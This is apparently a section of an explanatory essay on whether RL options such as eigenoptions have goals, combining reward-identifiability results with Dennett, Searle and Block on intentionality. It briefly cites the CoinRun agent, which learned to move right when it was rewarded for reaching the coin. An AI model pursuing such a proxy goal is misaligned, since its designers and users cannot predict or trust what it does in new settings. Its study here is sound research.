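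How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories that make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. But someone who wanted to help the agent would have to choose between them, because one implies taking it up the surface and the other implies taking it down.

For an eigenoption, the reversal is less strange than it sounds, because −e₁ is also an eigenvector and the software that computed e₁ could just as easily have returned −e₁. A program that stored −e₁ and minimised reward would run the same option, and few people would call that design perverse.

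### A known goal in a changed setting

Even when the goal is known and the agent is rational, its behaviour in one setting may not show what it will do in another, because the observer can't see what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that uses an internal model of cause and effect to maximise a utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1 and which the observer can measure. They assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every available decision in the setting where it was observed. The observer has seen the results of every decision in that setting.

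Now someone changes the setting by forcing a variable Z to take the value z. The observer wants to rule out some decision d*. If the agent has no other information when it decides, this is possible exactly when there is an alternative d with

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z).

P_d(z) is how often Z took the value z without being forced in the original setting after decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the worst d could do, which happens if it gets a utility of 0 in every case where Z has to be forced. The right side is the best d* could do, which happens if it gets a utility of 1 in all of those cases. A grounded agent might believe either extreme, because nobody has seen what forcing Z does.

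In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Z describes the patient's blood pressure, and Y is 1 if the outcome is good. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. A second drug then sets Z to 1 for everyone. The table shows two models the AI might have, with the outcomes of treatments 0 and 1 in that order.

| Patient type | Z before the change | Outcomes before the change | Model A, Z set to 1 | Model B, Z set to 1 |
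|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models match everything the observer saw before the change. With model A the AI would choose treatment 1, and with model B it would choose treatment 0.

The bounds follow from the 40% of patients who already had Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so they contribute 0.4 to treatment 1's average and 0.2 to treatment 0's. In the worst case for either treatment, it fails for all of the other 60% and the alternative works for all of them. Treatment 1's advantage is therefore at least 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and treatment 0's is at least 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't exclude either decision.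 If more than two thirds of patients had already had Z = 1, with the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

Weaker assumptions give looser bounds. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's probabilities be off by a total of 0.1, the bounds fell to about −0.55 and −0.88. The bounds were −0.64 and −0.82 for an AI that pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the good outcomes the observer measures. If the observer knows that Z will behave differently but not how, no record of past behaviour excludes anything.

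An option that meets an open wall for the first time is close to this last case. Let z stand for "the wall is open". As the share of training runs with an open wall approaches zero, the left side of the condition approaches 0 and the right side approaches 1. Even an observer who can measure the option's reward and has a perfect record of the closed room can then rule out nothing about the open one.

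But these are worst cases, and they count every model that fits the data, even contrived ones. An observer who had watched the CoinRun agent in ordinary levels could not have proved that it would walk through a passable wall, but "it moves right" would have been a good guess. Preferring simpler models is also more useful here than it was for choosing between a reward and its opposite, because these models predict different behaviour, which an experimenter can test by making the wall passable.

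### What more information can settle

Watching the same agent in several environments narrows the set of rewards that could explain its behaviour. In the corridor, the agent goes right whether it is rewarded for climbing e₁ or only for being in cell 9. If cell 8 is blocked, an agent with the first reward still goes as far as cell 7, while one with the second has no reason to go anywhere.

An agent's choices between gambles and certain outcomes can show the shape of a surface as well as its direction. Suppose an agent in cell 7 can stay there for good or take a gamble with a 60% chance of ending up in cell 9 and a 40% chance of cell 5. An agent that values height on e₁ stays, because cell 7 is worth 0.64 and the gamble is worth 0.59 on average, but an agent that values the cell number itself takes the gamble, because its average is 7.4.

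Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind for agents that also get a bonus for acting unpredictably. The behaviour of such an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines its reward up to a constant. Skalse and Abate point out that this work assumes a reward that depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. An eigenpurpose does depend on the next state. At a fixed discount factor, behaviour therefore cannot distinguish "climb" from "be high up" in any environment, because shaping leaves the best policies unchanged however the walls are arranged. Changing the discount factor could distinguish them if the agent makes random errors, because the reward for climbing is equivalent to 0.1 times the height at γ = 0.9 but only 0.01 times the height at γ = 0.99.

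All these results assume that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment and pursues it well. A trained option with its learning switched off may do neither. An eigenoption's reward also comes from the graph of its environment, so adding a wall changes the eigenvectors and therefore the reward. A researcher could keep the original reward and train a new policy for each room, but that means supplying the reward that the experiment was supposed to reveal. Varying the environment is still the right way to find out how a trained option generalises, but it is better suited to recovering the unknown rewards of animals and people than those of trained options.

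With an eigenoption, it is easier to read the program. The 2017 code picks the action with the largest intrinsic reward, which rules out the descending pair. Knowing how the agent plans matters as much as knowing the reward, because an observer who assumes the wrong planner will infer the wrong reward. For example, an observer who saw the one-step agent stop in cell 9 of the normalised e₃ surface, and took it for a planner with γ = 0.99, would wrongly conclude that cell 4 can't be much higher. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human planning will be free of such errors. An Atari agent's planner is a few lines of code, so options are much easier to study than people in this respect.

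Reading the program is less conclusive for trained options. It shows which reward the researchers used, but the policy may have learned some other rule, as in CoinRun.

### Which ambiguities matter for an option

Skalse and colleagues sensibly treat ambiguity as a problem only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. Someone who wants to predict what an option will do doesn't need to identify a unique goal, and may only need to rule out one dangerous action. The table applies this standard to explanations that fit the same recorded behaviour.

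| Explanations that fit | Where their predictions differ |
|---|---|
| Climb e, or be high up on e | Nowhere, for an optimal agent, if stopping in s pays e(s) |
| Climb e, or climb a surface three times as steep | Nowhere, for an optimal agent |
| Seek the highest reward for climbing, or the lowest reward for descending | Nowhere |
| Climb e₁, or get to cell 9 | Where the agent can't reach cell 9 |
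| Prefer cell 9, or prefer cell 4 but fail to see past a dip | On the other side of the dip, for example in cell 5 |
| Be in cell 9, or be at the ladder | Where the ladder is somewhere else |
| Value a step that a wall prevents, or avoid it | Where the wall is open |

If two descriptions of an option predict the same behaviour, the ambiguity between them is harmless to anyone who uses the option or wants to predict what it will do. An observer can say "it climbs" or "it likes to be high up", whichever is more convenient. Ambiguities that do affect predictions could mislead anyone who relies on the option in a new room.

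Behaviour can't show an agent's reward for a blocked step. Since the agent can never take the step, the reward could be a million or minus a million without affecting anything it does. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a method infers a reward from behaviour in one environment, and the reward can depend on the next state, then the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained for any action whose effects differ in a new environment. Even knowing the formula for an eigenpurpose doesn't help much. If the wall opens onto cells 10 to 15, the original eigenvector has no values for them, so the assigned reward doesn't specify whether the option should enter them.

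## The philosophical dispute: is a purpose more than a useful description?

We often predict the same behaviour whether we say that an option climbs or that it likes to be high up, but we can still ask whether either description is true. Suppose an eigenoption crosses a room in a platform game and stops at the foot of a ladder. Two people could agree on its path from every starting point, its reward and its code, and still disagree about whether it seeks the ladder, because they disagree about what it takes to have a purpose.

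### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player has three options:

- From the *physical stance*, the player applies the laws of physics to the machine's circuits. This would work in principle, but there is far too much to calculate.
- From the *design stance*, the player reads the program and works out what it will do, assuming that nothing breaks.
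- From the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the computer knows the position and wants to win, and asks what its best move would be.

The intentional stance is the riskiest, because it fails if the machine breaks down and also if the program plays badly. But even in 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to follow, so an opponent had no better way to predict their moves. For a stone rolling down a hill, physics is enough. A thermostat falls in between. We can say it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, but an engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need to.

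In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can predict such a computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he was happy to call these beliefs and desires "Intentional whatnots" instead. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that any system whose behaviour people can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

This claim needs a limit, because the strategy also predicts the behaviour of furniture. A lectern stays where it is, so we could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett rejects this case because we already knew that the lectern would stand still and made up the beliefs to fit, so the description gives us no new predictive power.

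We can easily do the same with an occupancy map. If we see that an option stops at the ladder, name the ladder as its goal and then "predict" that it will stop there, we have treated the option like the lectern. The goal is informative only if it lets us predict something we didn't use to choose it, such as the option's route from a new starting point.

### A goal as a pattern in behaviour

A goal defined as whatever makes prediction work may still be more than a convenient fiction. Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern can be real even though we find it only by looking for a good description. His example is a picture of 900 dots showing five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "five bars, except for these dots" is shorter if there are few exceptions. On this account, a pattern exists in data if *any* description is more efficient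 than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

We can apply the same test to an option. Suppose it makes 100 decisions. In each, it chooses among three actions, exactly one of which is best for reaching the ladder.

| Description of the 100 actions | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| List every action | 158 |
| "Hold right", with ten exceptions | 62 |
| "Take the best route to the ladder", with five exceptions | 42 |

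The last figure includes 4 bits to pick the ladder out of 16 places, 7 for the number of exceptions, 26 for when they occur and 5 for what the agent did instead. It leaves out the map and the route-finding method a reader would need to turn "best route" into actions.

Both short descriptions easily beat the list, so both pick out real patterns. Dennett accepts this consequence. Two people might bet on the next dot in a series, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both can get rich, and there may be no fact about which of them has found *the* pattern. Dennett thinks this can happen even with two interpretations of a person, which could differ on a momentous decision and still do equally well in the long run.

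The test for being a real pattern is therefore easy to pass, and even a reflex like "hold right" passes it. Showing that an option has a goal *rather than* a reflex requires the stricter comparison between agents and devices, where the goal has to explain the behaviour better than the best reflex does.

The case for attributing a goal to a system gets stronger as other ways of predicting its behaviour get harder to use. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a chess-playing computer could be built out of these cells, though it might need around ten trillion of them. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell over and over, but it would be much easier to look for a good chess move. In the nine-cell corridor, attributing a goal to the agent saves almost no effort, because a list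 of nine moves is just as easy to use.

### Searle and behaviour that is only "as if"

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that behaving correctly isn't enough for having a mind. He imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back answers that seem to come from a native speaker. The person still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. He also holds that we are speaking metaphorically when we say that a thermostat perceives the temperature.

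Searle's later work calls this "as-if" intentionality, in contrast with the real kind. Intentionality is the philosophers' word for being about something, as a belief or a desire is. A dry lawn only looks as if it is thirsty, whereas a person can really be thirsty. If as-if intentionality were enough for having a purpose, water running downhill would be trying to reach the bottom. A one-step eigenoption closely resembles this case, because it moves up a surface much as water runs down one. For Searle, the option would only behave as if it sought the ladder, and no further test of its behaviour could change that.

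Dennett thinks that the task of separating real believers from as-if ones either never ends or ends only when somebody declares where the line is. He instead starts with a simple thermostat and improves it. At first, its "belief" that the room is too cold has little to do with rooms, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank equally well. Then we let it see people shivering, tell it that it is in Winnipeg in December, and have it buy its own fuel. As we add these connections, the system could do fewer other jobs without a redesign, so it gradually makes more sense to say that its states are about heat and about this room, without any point at which a mere mechanism suddenly becomes a believer.

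This argument helps to place options on a scale. The option that climbs e₂ in the nine-cell corridor would also keep a water tank half full if we relabelled the cells as nine water levels and the actions as drain, fill and wait. A Wayfarer option that uses ropes in rooms it has never seen would be much harder to reassign, so there is more reason to say that its responses are about ropes.

But the argument doesn't refute Searle, who could accept every step and still insist that the improved thermostat understands nothing. The disagreement is about whether a system with all the right connections could still lack something. That matters a great deal for whether a machine can understand or feel, but it has little bearing on what an option will do next.

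### Block's machine that looks everything up

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* makes a more specific objection, about how a system produces its behaviour. Suppose programmers write down a sensible reply for every point that an hour's typed conversation could reach. A machine that only looks up these replies would converse as well as an intelligent person, yet Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster. If he is right, two systems could match in everything they do, and would do in other circumstances, while only one of them is intelligent.

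*GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a program that multiplies two numbers between 1 and 100. It can calculate each product when asked or look it up in a table of 10,000 entries prepared in advance, and nobody could tell from the answers which method it used.

The usual reply is that Block's machine is impossible to build. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no machine that relies on memorised answers could pass such a test. Dennett makes the related point that, because the number of situations grows so quickly, a finite system such as a brain has to generate its responses from more general principles. So in practice, rich behaviour is good evidence about what is going on inside.

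This reply fails for options in small grids, where a table with nine entries is an ordinary way to store a policy. We could run the one-step eigenoption in the corridor, copy its move in each cell into a table and discard e. The table and the eigenoption would behave identically from every start. Dennett would have to give both the same verdict, but Block could say that only the eigenoption works out where to go.

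Large environments can have too many states for an agent to store an action for each. The Atari console's 1,024 bits of memory, for example, have about 10³⁰⁸ possible states. An agent meets only a tiny fraction of them, though, and could conceivably memorise those. Its behaviour in unfamiliar rooms therefore matters, because a table of remembered screens would not help it there.

We can also look inside a program. Dennett thinks behaviour can follow a goal-like pattern without a matching pattern in the head. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that real beliefs and desires must be structures in the head. By Fodor's standard, the Atari eigenoption probably doesn't seek the ladder, since its reward is a list of weights on memory bits, none of which has to represent a ladder. The maze network is a better candidate because it has channels that track the cheese.

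### Whose purpose is it?

Searle suggests that we describe tools in mental terms because they extend our own purposes. A thermostat is for keeping a room warm because somebody made it for that. On this view, we can settle what an option is for simply by asking what its designers wanted.

Nobody intended the eigenoption to go to the ladder. It goes there as a by-product of a general method for generating rewards. An option that someone wrote by hand to reach the ladder could behave identically, but reaching the ladder really would be its purpose.

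| Option that stops at the ladder | Does "it seeks the ladder" predict well? | What produces the behaviour? | Did a designer choose the ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step eigenoption | Yes | A comparison of heights on e | No |
| Table copied from it | Yes | A lookup | No |
| Hand-written option for reaching the ladder | Yes | Whatever the programmer wrote | Yes |

The designers' intentions help in deciding whether an option has malfunctioned, but they are a poor guide to what it will do. In CoinRun, the designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but it learned to move to the right instead. The fact that someone else supplied a purpose also doesn't show that a system lacks one of its own. Dennett points out that evolution designed people to want what is generally good for them, yet a hungry person's desire for food still belongs to that person.

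### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that if the intentional stance is justified only because we can't do the physics, a more capable observer might not need it. Martians who could track every particle on Earth would predict everything we do without mentioning beliefs or desires, so perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as we are.

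Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares by telephone. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what those movements have in common, they miss a pattern that exists whether or not they care about it. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we can choose whether to adopt it.

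The Atari emulator is a fair substitute for the Martians, because it can calculate every frame exactly without using the concept of a ladder. If dozens of different joystick sequences, from dozens of starting points, all lead to the same ladder, that is a fact about the option and the game, and someone who had only the emulator's output could still fail to notice it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices the observer makes first. They start from four conditions for agency, and each needs such a choice. Applied to an option, they come out roughly as follows:

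- **A boundary.** Wayfarer computes the function u in one network and chooses an option's actions with another. If we count both networks as the agent, it rewards itself. If we count only the second, its reward comes from outside.
- **Being the source of its actions.** The answer depends on which causes we include. An observer who considers only the option and the joystick will say that the option is the source. One who includes the higher-level policy that selected the option may say that the policy is.
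- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, so we need a rule about which goals count as meaningful.
- **Adapting to circumstances.** An option takes different actions in different cells, which looks adaptive. It also always takes the same action in the same cell, which looks fixed.

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a related conclusion when they deny that goal-directedness has an objective measure. But a property can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both statements are objective. The analogy is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting one speed into the other, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues say they have neither defined frames mathematically nor proved their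 main claim. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing one, which would bring them close to Dennett.

### What the formal work adds

McGregor and colleagues formalise the intentional stance mathematically. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. An observer then imagines an environment for the system, which needn't be the real one, and an event that counts as success. If the system's behaviour maximises the chance that this event happens at least once, the observer may attribute to the system that goal and the belief that it is in that environment.

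Suppose success has a 10% chance of happening at each step an agent spends at the ladder, and the agent never finds out whether it has happened. An option that walks to the ladder and stays there is then behaving optimally. After ten steps at the ladder, an outsider would put the chance that success has already happened at 65%. But the agent's choices now matter only if it hasn't. McGregor and colleagues prove that the observer can always keep the attribution consistent by updating the agent's supposed beliefs as if success had not yet occurred. Under this attribution, the option is still trying to succeed while it waits at the ladder.

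McGregor and colleagues also prove that a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour for some goal and set of beliefs exactly when the system is deterministic. For any deterministic system, one such attribution is that "it believes that it must do precisely this or lose all hope of success". An option that always presses right meets this condition, as does any fixed sequence of moves. So whether a goal and beliefs can specify a behaviour in this way does not depend on how purposeful the behaviour is. They acknowledge as a limitation that their framework cannot rank attributions, since Dennett's idea depends on some attributions being more useful than others.

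McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. They also show that the link with determinism may not hold when memory is limited. In a simple version of a well-known puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember passing the first. Always turning off fails, and so does always driving on. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. Similarly, some randomness may be the best way for an option that sees only the last few frames to pursue a goal.

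Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but mean the same thing. They treat a reward function as a goal's form and the ranking of policies it produces as the goal's meaning. On this view, a reward for climbing e and the matching reward for being high up are two ways of writing one goal, so it would be a mistake to ask which of them the option really has.

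They also emphasise that goals can be combined in a way that behaviours can't. If a rat has one route that collects the large cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the large cheese and a small pink one, averaging the routes may miss both small cheeses. Similarly, in the corridor, an agent that adds e₁ and e₂ and climbs the sum stops in cell 6, while an agent that tosses a coin at each step to choose which option to copy wanders between cells 5 and 9 forever. This gives Block's distinction some practical content, because a program that still has e₁ and e₂ can immediately pursue their combination, but one with only the two tables of moves can't.

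Some goals can't be written as an ordinary reward. Suppose an agent passes two forks and its designers want it to turn the same way at both, either left twice or right twice. If the reward depends only on the current fork and the turn taken there, the totals for left-left and right-right add up to the same amount as those for left-right and right-left, because the same four rewards appear in both sums. The two acceptable routes therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem of this kind.

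### Having a goal and having an intention

Sticking to a choice is central to what many philosophers mean by an intention. The standard account is Michael Bratman's, from 1987. I might want to see a film and go out for dinner this evening but have time for only one. Once I decide on the film, I look up when it starts, turn down an invitation to dinner and stop weighing the two options, though I would change my plan if the film were cancelled. The intention leads me to find means, rules out conflicting plans and resists reconsideration, whereas a desire need not have any of these effects.

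Abel and Ho draw a related distinction between goals, desires and habits. A goal directs behaviour rationally, whereas a desire may have no effect on behaviour and a habit may affect it without being rational. An agent could have goals in this sense but no intentions if it simply did whatever looked best at each moment.

Taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer means treating it as having beliefs and desires, but not necessarily a plan that it has settled on. Dennett's terminology makes this distinction easy to overlook, although in 1971 he wrote "Intentional" with a capital letter to keep the broad notion of aboutness apart from what someone intends to do.

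The normalised e₃ surface in the corridor has two peaks, in cells 4 and 9. A one-step agent in cell 5 is about to move left to cell 4, but if someone pushes it to cell 7, it goes right to cell 9. A walker who had decided on cell 4 would normally turn back, since nothing about cell 4 has changed. The agent's behaviour is compatible with a goal such as "get to a nearby peak", but not with a commitment to the peak it was approaching.

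The options framework provides a kind of commitment, because the higher-level policy can't choose again until the current option stops. However, people keep or drop an intention for reasons, whereas a Wayfarer option is equally likely to stop whether it has just set out or is about to reach the ladder.

An intention needn't be a separate mental event. Dennett quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's view that practical reasoning describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". On this view, there is still much to look for in behaviour, such as preparatory steps and resistance to attractive distractions. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, would want more than this, because the same arm movements can be throwing a ball or part of a dance, depending on the mental state that caused them.

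### "Wants", "intent" and "purposeful"

People readily use such words. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 viewers a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening. Asked to write down what happened, all but one described the shapes as living beings, often with the large triangle as a bully. The shapes had no motives, but the film-makers had arranged their movements, so viewers who agreed about the story were responding to that arrangement. For the same reason, agreement among people who watch an option is weak evidence that the option has a purpose, and blind ratings should include aimless controls.

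Programmers face an additional temptation because they get to name things. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that it understood something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. He thought the General Problem Solver should have had a name like "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

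That name would suit a one-step eigenoption rather well. "Eigenpurpose" is harmless as long as readers remember that it stands for e(s′) − e(s). If we call it "difference reward" instead, the exploration results are just as impressive, but the claim that an agent following a difference reward demonstrates intent clearly needs an argument.

Still, banning these words would be a mistake. Dennett defends a "conceptually innocent" kind of anthropomorphism, which borrows the ideas of information, goals and rational action without assuming that the system has human feelings. Such language can help even when nobody takes it literally. An electrician advising Dennett on how to protect a water pump told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best, and the advice was sound. Likewise, saying that an agent "goes for the ladder" can replace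 a page of coordinates.

The shorthand misleads when readers take a word to mean more than the researchers have tested. "Purposeful" was fairly safe in its original sense of "not aimless". "Wants to reach a specific lane" suggests that the chicken would return to the lane if something moved it away, and the histograms don't show whether it would. "Intent" is the hardest to defend because it suggests a commitment, and an agent that makes a new choice on every frame by comparing immediate rewards hasn't committed to anything.
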